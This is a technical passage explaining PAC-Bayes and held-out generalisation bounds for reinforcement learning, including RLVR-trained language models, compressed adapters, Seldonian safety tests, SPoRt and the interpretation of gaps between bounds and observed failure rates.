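Each of the 50 certificates in a run has its own failure probability of 0.1, so on average up to five of them may be too high even if every assumption is correct.

Readers may treat a plot of the certified return during training as a guarantee for the entire curve. For the whole curve to hold with 90% confidence, each of the 50 certificates needs δ = 0.1/50 = 0.002. With a KL divergence of zero and 100 episodes per certificate, the penalty then rises from 11.5 to 18.2 for a mixing parameter of 100, and from 36.5 to 57.4 for 1,000. Hoeffding's bound rises from 10.7 to 17.5.

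The same correction is needed if an engineer installs the version with the highest certificate. An engineer who commits before training to use only the final version and quote only its certificate can keep δ at 0.1.

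## A language model trained on tasks with checkable answers

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for a language model with about four billion weights after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Their policy is the model Qwen3.5-4B. They handle dependent steps as PAC-Bayes Control does, by counting a whole episode, from prompt to finished answer, as one data point.

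In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates several answers to each prompt and a program checks them, for example by comparing a result with the known solution or by running code against unit tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. With these rewards, the expected return equals the model's expected accuracy, so a lower bound on expected return is also a lower bound on expected accuracy.

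### Random text as a fixed function

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A bound has to cover this randomness as well as the random choice of prompts.

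Zhu and colleagues separate the two with the *Gumbel-max trick*. Before the model starts writing, they imagine drawing a random number for every token at every step, by taking U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing ξ = −ln(−ln U). At each step the model then picks the token with the highest value of

score / temperature + ξ

where the temperature sets how varied the text is. Each token wins with exactly the probability that the model gave it. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, the first wins for 70% of the possible noise values. Once the noise is fixed, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. Training cannot change the distribution of the noise, just as it could not change the wind in PAC-Bayes Control.

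*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already used this kind of rewriting to study generalisation, but Zhu and colleagues point out that its results covered only simulations with small networks.

### A prior that favours short descriptions

A PAC-Bayes bound also needs a prior over policies. Zhu and colleagues use the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives a policy h the probability

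P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) / Z

Here K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit halves the prior probability. The posterior puts all its weight on one policy, so the guarantee covers the one model that a user installs, with no random draw of weights. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that the KL divergence in this case is ln(1/P(h)).

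Nobody can compute K(h), but any file from which a fixed program can rebuild the policy gives an upper limit. If the file has C(h) bits, then

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h)

The last term accounts for marking where the file ends. The file only has to describe the *adapter*, the small set of numbers that training adds. The base model's four billion weights stay frozen and count as part of the rebuilding program, so the file doesn't have to contain them.

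Bounds of this type came from image classification, where *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) made them much tighter. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended them to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) applied them to larger models. Zhu and colleagues needed the Gumbel-max trick because the reward in RLVR depends on text the model has yet to write, whereas the pretraining loss on a given document is a single number.

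### The bound and its bit budget

Theorem 1 says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy h at once,

R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − Δ (1 + 1/√n) √( [ C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h) + ln(2/δ) ] / 2m )

- R(h) is the expected reward on new prompts from the same source.
- R̂(h) is the average reward over the m training prompts, with n answers to each.
- Δ is the range of the reward, which is 1 for right-or-wrong scoring.
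- The 1 in the first bracket gives the *extrinsic* penalty, for having only m prompts.
- The 1/√n gives the *intrinsic* penalty, for having only n answers per prompt. With n = 64 it adds an eighth to the extrinsic penalty.

(The appendix prints the final inequality with its direction reversed, but Hoeffding's inequality, on which the proof rests, works equally well both ways.)

Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the average score of the 64 answers to each prompt removes the intrinsic penalty of 1/√n and leaves the bound otherwise unchanged. This works because, for a fixed policy, these averages lie between 0 and 1, have expected value R(h), and are independent across prompts.

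Writing 64 answers to each of 456,285 maths prompts would take 29 million answers. Zhu and colleagues instead score a random subsample of m₀ = 4,096 training prompts. Their Corollary 1 replaces R̂(h) with the average over the subsample, changes ln(2/δ) to ln(3/δ), and subtracts one more term:

Δ √( ln(3/δ) / 2m₀ )

With δ = 0.05 this costs 2.2 percentage points. It doesn't depend on C(h), because the adapter was complete before anyone drew the subsample. (In their blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Zhu and colleagues give the subsample as 14,096 prompts. The paper's figure of 4,096 reproduces its reported gaps of 6 to 11 points, whereas 14,096 would give about 5 to 10.)

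Zhu and colleagues tried ten levels of rounding for the adapter and reported the tightest bound. They add 4 bits to C(h) for this choice, which covers the main penalty, but they leave the subsampling term uncorrected. If they compared the ten bounds on subsampled scores, that term should use ln(30/δ) instead of ln(3/δ), which would raise it from 2.2 to 2.8 points.

The formula can also be run backwards to find out how large the adapter may be. Suppose a designer with 456,285 prompts accepts an extrinsic penalty of 7 points at δ = 0.05. The expression in square brackets may then be at most

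2 × 456,285 × 0.07² ≈ 4,472

Subtracting about 22 for the two logarithms and dividing by ln 2 leaves a budget of about 6,420 bits, or 800 bytes. If the 7 points must also cover the intrinsic penalty, the budget falls to about 5,070 bits. Halving the penalty cuts the budget to roughly a quarter. An adapter of more than about 1.3 million bits makes the bound vacuous whatever the model's accuracy.

### From a large teacher to an adapter of under a kilobyte

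LoRA is the usual way to fine-tune a large model with little compute. It freezes the weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that even rank 1, the smallest setting, trains about three million numbers for a model with eight billion weights. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a rank-1 adapter for their smaller model is still more than 500 times too big.

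They therefore use TinyLoRA, which Morris and colleagues designed for much smaller updates. It first finds the directions in which a weight matrix W acts most strongly, using a standard factorisation into U, Σ and V. It then changes W only within those directions:

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

The matrices P₁ to P_u are random but fixed, and a computer can regenerate them from a seed, so they require no bits. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u. Zhu and colleagues use u = 16 at each of 249 places in the model, for a total of 3,984 numbers.

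Morris and colleagues raised a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91% by using reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. Their explanation is that a worked solution contains many details that don't matter for getting the answer right, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, all of it relevant.

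A reward that carries so little information is also slow to learn from, especially for a small adapter. Zhu and colleagues get round this by splitting the work into three stages, which they call Progressive RLVR:

1. Train a *teacher* by RLVR with an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter, which has ample capacity.
2. Train a *student* with a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the teacher. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. This is *on-policy distillation*.
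3. Round each of the student's 3,984 numbers to one of five levels, which is *quantisation*.

The theorem holds however training finds the adapter, so the teacher's size does not loosen the bound. The final file lists the five levels (80 bits), records which of the ten rounding schemes was used (4 bits) and gives the level of each number in a compressed code. If all five levels are about equally common, each number takes about 2.3 bits. In programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers fall on a single level near zero, and the code uses less than one bit per number.

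### Four domains

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of four domains. The general knowledge domain combines medical, legal, scientific and logic questions. In Text-to-SQL, the model translates a plain-English question into a database query. It has up to five turns and uses the earlier ones to explore the database. The last two columns below follow from the corollary, using the paper's adapter sizes, 64 answers per prompt and δ = 0.05. The gap includes the 2.2 points for subsampling.

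| Domain | Training prompts | Adapter size (bits) | Extrinsic and intrinsic penalty (points) | Gap below the student's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Text-to-SQL has the smallest gap despite having the largest adapter, because it has five times as many prompts as programming and more than five times as many as any other domain.

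All four bounds exceed the base model's accuracy before training, by between 9 and 51 points. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence of new capabilities that extend beyond the training data. Some of the gain may instead come from learning the answer format. In Text-to-SQL, the base model scores only about 5%, and the checker accepts a query only if the model marks it as the final answer in a prescribed format. Learning that format would raise accuracy even if the model's command of SQL stayed the same.

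Compression also lowers the student's accuracy. The student's adapter is 14,796 times more compressible than a standard LoRA adapter and keeps 84% to 97% of the performance. In the three smaller domains, distillation and quantisation lower accuracy by 6 to 11 points, a loss about as large as the statistical penalties. In Text-to-SQL, the bound is only 8 points below the teacher's accuracy, and compression accounts for about 2 of those points.

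The ablations suggest that both the small adapter and the teacher are necessary. With an ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same model, the bound was vacuous at every level of quantisation. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, with a rank-1 adapter had a bound slightly above random guessing but below its accuracy before training. Training the TinyLoRA adapter directly by RLVR, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average. Finer rounding didn't help beyond a point, because the extra bits lowered the bound more than the added accuracy raised it. Rounding to two levels destroyed most of what the adapter had learned.

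As with the robots, the result depends on what counts as an independent case. The 2.5 million Text-to-SQL questions refer to only 16,583 databases, about 153 questions for each. The 6-point bound applies to new questions from the same mixture and assumes that the questions are drawn independently. For a claim about databases the model has never seen, each database counts as one data point. Setting m to 16,583 instead of 2.5 million raises the extrinsic and intrinsic penalty from 3.7 to about 46 points.

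### The same guarantee from a test set

A held-out test of the student would have been much tighter. If Zhu and colleagues had set aside 4,096 prompts and scored the finished student on them, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the bound

√( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 4,096) ) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points below the observed accuracy, whatever the size of the adapter. To match the 10.9-point gap in mathematics, about 130 held-out prompts would have been enough. Text-to-SQL would have needed about 420.

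The paper contains nearly the same result. For prompts from a different distribution, Zhu and colleagues prove a second theorem, which needs m′ labelled prompts from that distribution and n′ answers to each. Its penalty is

Δ (1 + 1/√n′) √( ln(2/δ) / 2m′ )

The adapter's size no longer affects the penalty, because the adapter was fixed before anyone looked at the new prompts. The proof also holds when the new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. For 4,096 fresh maths prompts with 64 answers each, the theorem gives a penalty of 2.4 points, compared with 10.9 from the main result.

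A test set could also certify the teacher, which the compression bound cannot do because it covers only the student. If the teacher performed as well on 4,096 held-out prompts as it did in training, its guaranteed accuracy would be roughly 12 to 20 points above the student's compression bound in the three smaller domains, and 6 points above it in Text-to-SQL. A company that wants both high accuracy and a high guarantee would do better to deploy the teacher and test it.

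The usual argument for a training-data bound, that it withholds no data from training, is weak here. Each stage of training ran for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so the teacher and the student each used at most 12,800 of at least 438,908 prompts. Even if Zhu and colleagues tried three learning rates in both stages and no two runs shared a prompt, about 380,000 maths prompts would have been left unused and could have served as test data without changing the model's training.

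The argument is more plausible when labelled data are scarce. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) computed compression bounds for language models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. They compared these with held-out bounds while varying the share of data withheld from training. On their smallest dataset, with 792 examples, the compression bound was better by up to 27 points when they withheld very little, but the held-out bound was better once they withheld about 10%, or some 80 examples. With 28,984 examples, the held-out bound became better at about 1%, and with 300,567 the two never differed by more than 3 points. These results agree with what Foong and colleagues found on artificial tasks.

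Both kinds of bound can fail if the base model has already seen the prompts. Lamb and colleagues state that the frozen model must be independent of the data in the bound, because the prior depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues used public datasets, some years older than Qwen3.5, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that the pretraining data of earlier Qwen models included similar problems. If Qwen3.5 learned some of the answers in pretraining, a very short adapter might be enough to bring them out, and the bound would overstate accuracy on problems the model has not seen. A test set from the same sources would have the same flaw, but it would be easier to fix, because a tester can write 130 new maths problems after the model's release and nobody is likely to write 456,285.

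### Evidence about why the model generalises

The better argument for a compression bound is that it helps explain the model's accuracy, because it reflects the size of the change that produced that accuracy, which a test score alone does not measure. The maths adapter has about one bit for every 59 training prompts, so it cannot be storing their answers. The student must have learned either something more general, such as a habit of checking its work or finishing within the length limit, or a way to use knowledge already in the base model. The same is probably true of most of what the teacher learned, since the student keeps most of the teacher's performance.

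*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* goes further and argues that compressibility alone explains many of the ways neural networks generalise. *Position* (2025), a critique of such measures, objects that a tight bound need not identify the cause of generalisation. If compression noticeably raises the training error, the bound may reflect the compression method more than the original network. This objection applies to Zhu and colleagues' results in the three domains where compression lost 6 to 11 points, at least for conclusions about the teacher.

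Lamb and colleagues' results are also evidence against using the size of the bound to measure how well a model generalises. Shorter adapters had tighter bounds in nearly all of their comparisons, as expected, because the formula penalises length. On their largest dataset, the ordinary LoRA adapters had vacuous bounds, while the shortest adapters had error rates guaranteed to be no higher than 17% to 23%. But on test data, the ordinary adapters had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than the shortest adapters.

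## Algorithms that release a policy only if its bound is good enough

Ranking models by their bounds can favour the less accurate one, as it did with the language models that judge other models' outputs. Bounds are better suited to deciding whether a policy may run. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that make this decision when the designer has some environments to train on and wants a policy that will be safe in other environments from the same distribution.

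These are *Seldonian* algorithms. The user defines what counts as safe and chooses δ, and the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the usual design. With environments as the data points, it has three steps:

1. Split the available environments into a training set and a safety-test set.
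2. Choose one candidate policy by any method, using only the training set.
3. Run the candidate in the test environments and compute an upper bound on its failure rate with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is at or below the user's limit, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The third step can use any of the bounds for fresh test runs, but the split has to leave enough environments for it. With a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05, the algorithm would reject even a policy that never fails if the test set had 28 or fewer environments.

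Kostas and colleagues give guarantees for several definitions of safety, such as a limit on the failure rate or a minimum average return. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, combines safety and performance by outputting a minimum reward along with the policy. It limits the chance of a scenario in which the policy either breaks a safety constraint or earns less than that minimum.

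Chittepu and colleagues count "No Solution Found" as a safe result and leave the next step to the user. The user may go back to an earlier model, but doing so is only as safe as that model.

### Passing an unsafe policy and rejecting a safe one

Suppose the user's limit on the failure rate is L, the policy's true failure rate is p and its bound is B. The rule releases an unsafe policy only if p is above L and B is at or below L. In that case B is below p, so the bound is wrong. A valid bound is wrong with probability at most δ, so the rule releases an unsafe policy with probability at most δ.

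This argument doesn't depend on how loose the bound is. A loose bound makes it harder for any policy to pass, so its drawback is that the algorithm rejects more safe policies.

With a failure-rate limit of 10%, δ = 0.05 and 200 independent test runs, a policy passes under the exact binomial bound if it fails at most 12 times. Hoeffding's looser bound adds 8.7 percentage points to the observed failure rate, so under it a policy passes only if it fails at most twice.

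| True failure rate | Chance of passing, exact binomial bound | Chance of passing, Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | 68% |
| 4% | 94% | 1.2% |
| Just over 10% | 3.2% | 0.00002% |

Under both tests, an unsafe policy passes at most 5% of the time. But a policy with a true failure rate of 4%, well within the limit, nearly always passes the first test and almost never passes the second. The second test, which uses Hoeffding's bound, would need roughly 660 runs to accept this policy about 94% of the time. Alternatively, the designer could train a safer policy, since one that fails 1% of the time passes the second test in two out of three attempts.

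An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the safety guarantee. Evidence that an algorithm with this guarantee works therefore has to include how often it returns a policy, as well as how often it returns an unsafe one.

The failure probability also doesn't limit the share of released policies that are unsafe. If 950 of 1,000 candidates have failure rates just over 10% and the other 50 have failure rates of 4%, the exact binomial test would pass about 30 of the unsafe candidates and 47 of the safe ones, so almost 40% of the released policies would be unsafe. The share is this high because most of the candidates were unsafe, even though the test's guarantee holds for each one.

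### Trying again after a rejection

A team whose candidate fails the test will usually want to retrain and try again. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) studied repeated use of this kind of rule for policies learned from recorded data, and gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of accepting an unsafe policy at some point in k attempts. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With δ = 0.05, ten attempts could therefore have up to a 50% chance of letting an unsafe policy through. Using δ/10 in each test lowers the limit to 5%.

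The kδ limit holds even if every attempt uses the same test environments, provided that the team learns from a failed test only that the candidate failed, because the order in which the team will try candidates then doesn't depend on the test data. If the team looks at which environments caused the failures and trains on them, those environments become training data and the next test needs new ones.

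### The same rule for a language model

Chittepu and colleagues apply the rule to language models trained on human preferences. They train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the *cost model*, to score how harmful it is. They choose a candidate to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. They then test its safety on prompts they did not use to choose it.

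During training, these algorithms add a multiple of the estimated uncertainty to the candidate policy's average cost, which makes the limit stricter than the test requires. The resulting margin makes it less likely that a loose bound will cause the policy to fail the test.

In 30 trials with a small model (Qwen2-1.5B) and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed and none was unsafe. If the trials were independent, this would limit the rate of unsafe releases to 9.5% at 95% confidence, just within the allowed 10%. They were not fully independent, because Chittepu and colleagues resampled the datasets from one larger dataset. The experiment also couldn't show whether the test catches unsafe candidates, because all the candidates were safe. Candidates with an average cost slightly above the limit would have tested that.

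A second experiment, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, compared the method with Safe RLHF, which has a similar training objective but no safety test. The new method produced safe models at all five cost limits, while Safe RLHF produced an unsafe model at each of the two strictest. Each comparison was run only once, so the results give little evidence of how often either method fails.

The bound applies to the average score from the cost model. If 99 answers score −1 and one very harmful answer scores +20, the average is −0.79, which is well below a limit of zero. The bound assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality would avoid this assumption if the costs have a known range. They also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those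 in the test, although users may rephrase harmful requests to get round a model's refusals.

### SPoRt: staying close to a safe policy

Testing a candidate policy usually means running it, which can be dangerous outside a simulator. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) derive a bound that is available before the new policy has run. They start with a *base policy* that is known to be safe and limit how far the new *task policy* may depart from it.

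The probability of any particular episode is a product of several factors. The environment supplies the probability of the starting state and of each change of state, and the policy supplies the probability of each action. Switching policies changes only the action probabilities. Suppose the task policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as the base policy does, in any state:

π_task(a | s) ≤ α π_base(a | s)

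An episode with T actions can then become at most α × α × … × α = α^T times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the episodes that violate the safety requirement gives

ε_task ≤ ε_base α^T

where ε_base is an upper bound on the base policy's chance of a violation in one episode, and ε_task is the corresponding chance for the task policy. The user doesn't need to know how the environment works, but it must be the same for both policies.

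The factor α^T grows very quickly. The table below uses a base bound of 0.9%, the value in the experiments of Cloete and colleagues.

| Actions per episode | Bound on violations with α = 1.1 | Largest α that keeps the bound at or below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 1.27 |
| 21 | 6.7% | 1.12 |
| 50 | vacuous | 1.05 |
| 100 | vacuous | 1.02 |
| 500 | vacuous | 1.005 |

In an episode of 500 steps, the length used for PAC-Bayes Soft Actor-Critic, no action could become more than about 0.5% more likely.

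The bound is this loose because it is based on the worst case, in which every action in every dangerous episode becomes α times as likely. Probabilities add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely, and the new policy may well favour safe actions.

Cloete and colleagues enforce the cap by replacing the task policy's action distribution at each step with the closest one that satisfies it. They call this a *projection*. Both policies draw their actions from Gaussians, so the cap limits how far the average action can move from the base policy's. Under their formula, it can move by at most about 0.11 base-policy standard deviations when α = 1.12, and about 2.5 when α = 100. A base policy that acts more randomly therefore leaves more room for improvement.

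SPoRt modifies an unsuitable policy until its bound is acceptable, whereas the Seldonian rule rejects it. At α = 1, the modified policy is the same as the base policy.

### How much speed the bound allowed

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that must reach a goal within a time limit without entering a circular hazard. They ran the base policy about 10,000 times to obtain the 0.9% bound, with a failure probability of one in ten million. To keep T small, they let the robot choose an action only a tenth as often as usual and cut the time limit from 100 actions to 21. The base policy took 14 actions on average to reach the goal.

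The task policy was meant to get there faster. Cloete and colleagues trained one version without regard to the hazard and applied the projection afterwards. They trained the other with the projection applied throughout, so that the policy learned to perform well under the cap.

| α | Bound from the policy ratio | Average actions to the goal, projection after training | Average actions to the goal, projection during training |
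|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | about 10% | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 100 | vacuous | 11.3 | 12.0 |

Raising the bound from 0.9% to 10% made the robot only 2.1% faster. At α = 1.25, the bound was already vacuous.

Cloete and colleagues also ran each projected policy for 1,000 episodes and computed a bound from the violations. For α between 1 and 1.25, this bound stayed at about 2.5%. The bound from the policy ratio is lower only when α is below about 1.05. For a larger α, testing the policy directly gives a better guarantee, but it requires running an untested policy for 1,000 episodes.

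With projection during training, the bound from test runs was still about 2.5% at α = 100, where the robot was 14.3% faster than with the base policy. A user who enforced a 10% limit through the policy ratio would have rejected this policy even though it was well within the limit. The version with projection after training was 19.3% faster at α = 100 but had many more violations, and its average path went through the hazard. The bound from the policy ratio is vacuous for both policies, so it can't be used to determine which one is safe.

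SPoRt has an advantage when a policy changes many times during training. If the base bound is correct, the inequality holds for every policy within the cap at once, so a single failure probability of one in ten million covers the whole of training. By contrast, each of the 50 certificates from PAC-Bayes Soft Actor-Critic needed its own failure probability.

However, the bound applies to each episode separately. Training with the projection took 30,000 actions, or roughly 2,000 episodes, so a 10% bound would allow about 200 violations on average over that training. Cloete and colleagues first trained the base policy with an ordinary algorithm, and the guarantee doesn't cover that training, which included several violations.

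The same theorem can cover a change in the environment if the user can set an upper limit on the factor by which any state transition becomes more likely. If that limit is 1.05, the bound for a 21-step episode rises by a further factor of 1.05²¹, or about 2.8. In an unknown environment, the user would have to assume the limit, because the method provides no way to check it.

### Choosing the cap from data

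Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, also cap the ratio between a new policy and a safe one, but they use the safe policy's recorded losses to set the cap. They estimate the new policy's risk by applying importance weights to these losses. Starting from the safe policy, they raise the cap as long as a cautious version of this estimate stays within the user's tolerance. The cap therefore depends on which actions caused losses in the data, whereas SPoRt assumes that every dangerous episode becomes as likely as the cap allows.

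The method treats a whole answer to a medical question, or a whole proposed molecule, as one action. In the molecular design experiments, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results, because the algorithm wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made.

Unlike the guarantees of Kostas and colleagues and SPoRt, this one builds on *conformal risk control*, which limits the expected loss averaged over both possible draws of the recorded data and new cases. One unlucky dataset can still lead to a policy whose risk is above the tolerance, and no δ limits how often this happens.

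## What the gap between a bound and the observed error means

SPoRt's bound was loose mainly because of its worst-case assumption. Most gaps have several causes, and a designer can separate them by computing several bounds from the same data.

The drone designer from the opening example has 1,000 training environments, an observed failure rate of 5%, a KL divergence of 10 and δ = 0.01. Each row of the table adds one cause of the gap.

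| Calculation | Result | Points added | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 5.0% | | |
| Exact binomial bound, policy fixed in advance | 6.8% | 1.8 | Only 1,000 runs |
| Chernoff bound, policy fixed in advance | 7.4% | 0.6 | Simpler formula |
| PAC-Bayes-kl bound, KL divergence 0 | 8.4% | 1.0 | The factor 2√N in the theorem |
| PAC-Bayes-kl bound, KL divergence 10 | 10.4% | 2.0 | Choosing the policy with the same data |
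| Square-root version of the same bound | 14.7% | 4.3 | Formula that is easier to optimise |

Learning from the same data accounts for 2.0 of the 9.7 points, less than half of what the square-root formula adds. A better formula than the kl version could not lower the bound much further, because Foong and colleagues proved that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes argument can go below the value obtained by dropping the factor 2√N. Here that value is 9.6%.

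The size of each step depends on the order of the rows. If the designer used the square-root formula throughout, the KL divergence would add 3.1 points instead of 2.0.

The table gives the gap between the bound and the failure rate in training, which tends to be lower than the true failure rate. If the true rate is 6%, the 5.4-point gap for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound consists of 1 point of overfitting and 4.4 points of slack in the bound. When test runs come from a different distribution, the measured gap also includes the resulting change in the failure rate, which *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* calls the external error. This change can be an increase or a decrease, and more training environments from the old distribution won't remove it.

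### The uncertainty in a measured gap

Nobody can observe the true failure rate, so a measured gap is only an estimate. Suppose the drone fails in 8 of 100 fresh environments. The observed rate is 2.4 points below the 10.4% bound, but the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 3.5% to 15.2%. The true rate could be 6.9 points below the bound or 4.8 points above it.

An observed failure rate can exceed the bound by chance even when the bound holds. A policy whose true failure rate equals the bound of 10.4% has about a 24% chance of failing 13 or more times in 100 runs, but less than a 3% chance of failing 17 or more times. Seventeen failures would therefore be fair evidence that the true rate is higher than the bound.

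A bound that turns out to be too low may still have been valid, because δ = 0.01 allows one sample in 100 to produce such a bound. Often, though, it is more likely that an assumption was wrong, such as the assumption that the training and test environments came from the same distribution. Repeating the whole procedure would help to distinguish these explanations, because if 100 independent bounds were all valid at δ = 0.01, five or more would be too low only about 0.3% of the time.

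### Large gaps, small gaps and validity

A large gap is weak evidence against a policy, since most of its causes are unrelated to how well the policy performs. For the simulated vehicle, adding training environments shrank the gap but hardly changed the success rate.

A bad policy can also have a smaller gap than a good one. For a policy that fails in 95% of the drone designer's 1,000 environments, with the same KL divergence and δ, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 98.2%. The gap is 3.2 points, compared with 5.4 points for the policy that fails in 5%, because failure rates vary less from sample to sample the closer they are to 0% or 100%.

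A small gap does not show that a bound is valid. A tester could run a policy 100 times, add one percentage point to the observed failure rate and call the result a bound. The gap would always be one point. But if the true failure rate is 10%, the supposed bound would be too low whenever the policy failed eight times or fewer, which happens 32% of the time.

A very small gap can be a warning sign. At 99% confidence, the exact binomial bound for a held-out test with 50 failures in 1,000 independent runs is 1.8 percentage points above the observed failure rate. A smaller reported gap for the same counts and confidence level may rely on an additional assumption or an inflated count of data points.

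### Ranking policies by their bounds

Suppose policy A has a true failure rate of 2% and a bound of 12%, while policy B has a true failure rate of 5% and a bound of 10%. Both bounds are correct. A designer who picks the policy with the lower bound will install B, which fails two and a half times as often as A.

Such a reversal can happen with ordinary numbers. With δ = 0.01, the PAC-Bayes-kl formula would give these bounds for KL divergences of about 61 for A and 8 for B if both policies were trained on 1,000 environments and failed there at their true rates. Policy A could be a neural network that moved far from its prior, and B a single rule chosen from a list of about 3,000.

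Two upper bounds can't establish which policy is better, because neither limits how low the failure rate might be. To show that A is better, the designer needs an upper bound for A that is below a lower bound for B. Runs in new environments could provide such bounds. If A failed in 10 of 500 new environments and B in 25 of 500, the upper bound for A would be 3.4% and the lower bound for B 3.5%, each at 95% confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, so the designer could conclude at that level that A has the lower failure rate.

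Bounds rank policies more reliably when they all have the same penalty, but the order is then the same as for the observed failure rates, so the bounds add nothing to the comparison. The original bounds are still useful to a user with a limit of 10%, because on that evidence B qualifies and A does not.

### What a correlation establishes

Researchers often support a bound by showing that it rises and falls with the test error across many models. Such a correlation can't show that the bound is valid, because dividing every bound by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, even though most of the resulting numbers may then be below the true errors.

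The correlation may also come from the training error, which is part of the bound. If the penalty is the same for every policy, the bound correlates with the test error exactly as well as the training error does. A fair test of the theory would therefore compare how well the bound and the training error alone predict the test error. The correlations above 0.9 for walking robots do not show which predicts better.

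In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues controlled for this in a study of image classifiers. They trained more than 10,000 networks to the same training loss and compared 40 complexity measures, many of them from generalisation bounds, with the difference between test and training error. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

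They also varied seven training choices, such as depth, width and learning rate, because a single choice can produce a misleading correlation. A measure that recorded only network depth and was otherwise random would have had a τ of 0.362. When they compared only networks that differed in one choice at a time and averaged the results, its τ dropped to 0.11. Similarly, a bound for robot policies could have a high correlation just by separating easy robots from difficult ones.

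In the study, PAC-Bayes and related measures did best overall, while many measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with generalisation. But *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each one, however well it did on average, always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

More recently, *Position* reported that switching the optimiser for an image classifier changed the path norm, a popular measure, from roughly 100,000 to about 0.1, although the test error barely moved. A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training method, but it gave nearly identical values for three datasets of very different difficulty. A designer could reasonably use a correlated measure to choose which policies to test, if the correlation holds among the kind of policies being compared.

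### Uniform convergence and its limits

Better proofs can close some gaps, but theorems from 2019 onwards show that others will remain. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, studied *uniform convergence* bounds, which limit the difference between true and observed error for every classifier in a set at once. Most classical bounds rely on uniform convergence. A smaller set gives a tighter bound, so they used the smallest useful set, which contains only the classifiers that the training algorithm learns from typical datasets.

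Their main example is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Each input has a few coordinates that indicate the correct class and a much larger number, D, that contain only random noise. After one step of training on N examples, the classifier works as follows:

- On any input, the informative coordinates contribute 4 towards the correct class.
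- On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 more, because the weights have absorbed that example's noise.
- On a new input, the noise contributes about zero on average, with a standard deviation of 32√(N/D). If D is 1,000 times N, this is about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.

If the noise in every training example is reversed, it contributes −32 instead of 32, the total falls to about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset was just as likely to occur as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small share of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, so it cannot exclude each classifier's own bad dataset. It therefore has to allow for a difference of almost 100 percentage points between observed and true error, which makes it nearly vacuous for a classifier that hardly ever fails.

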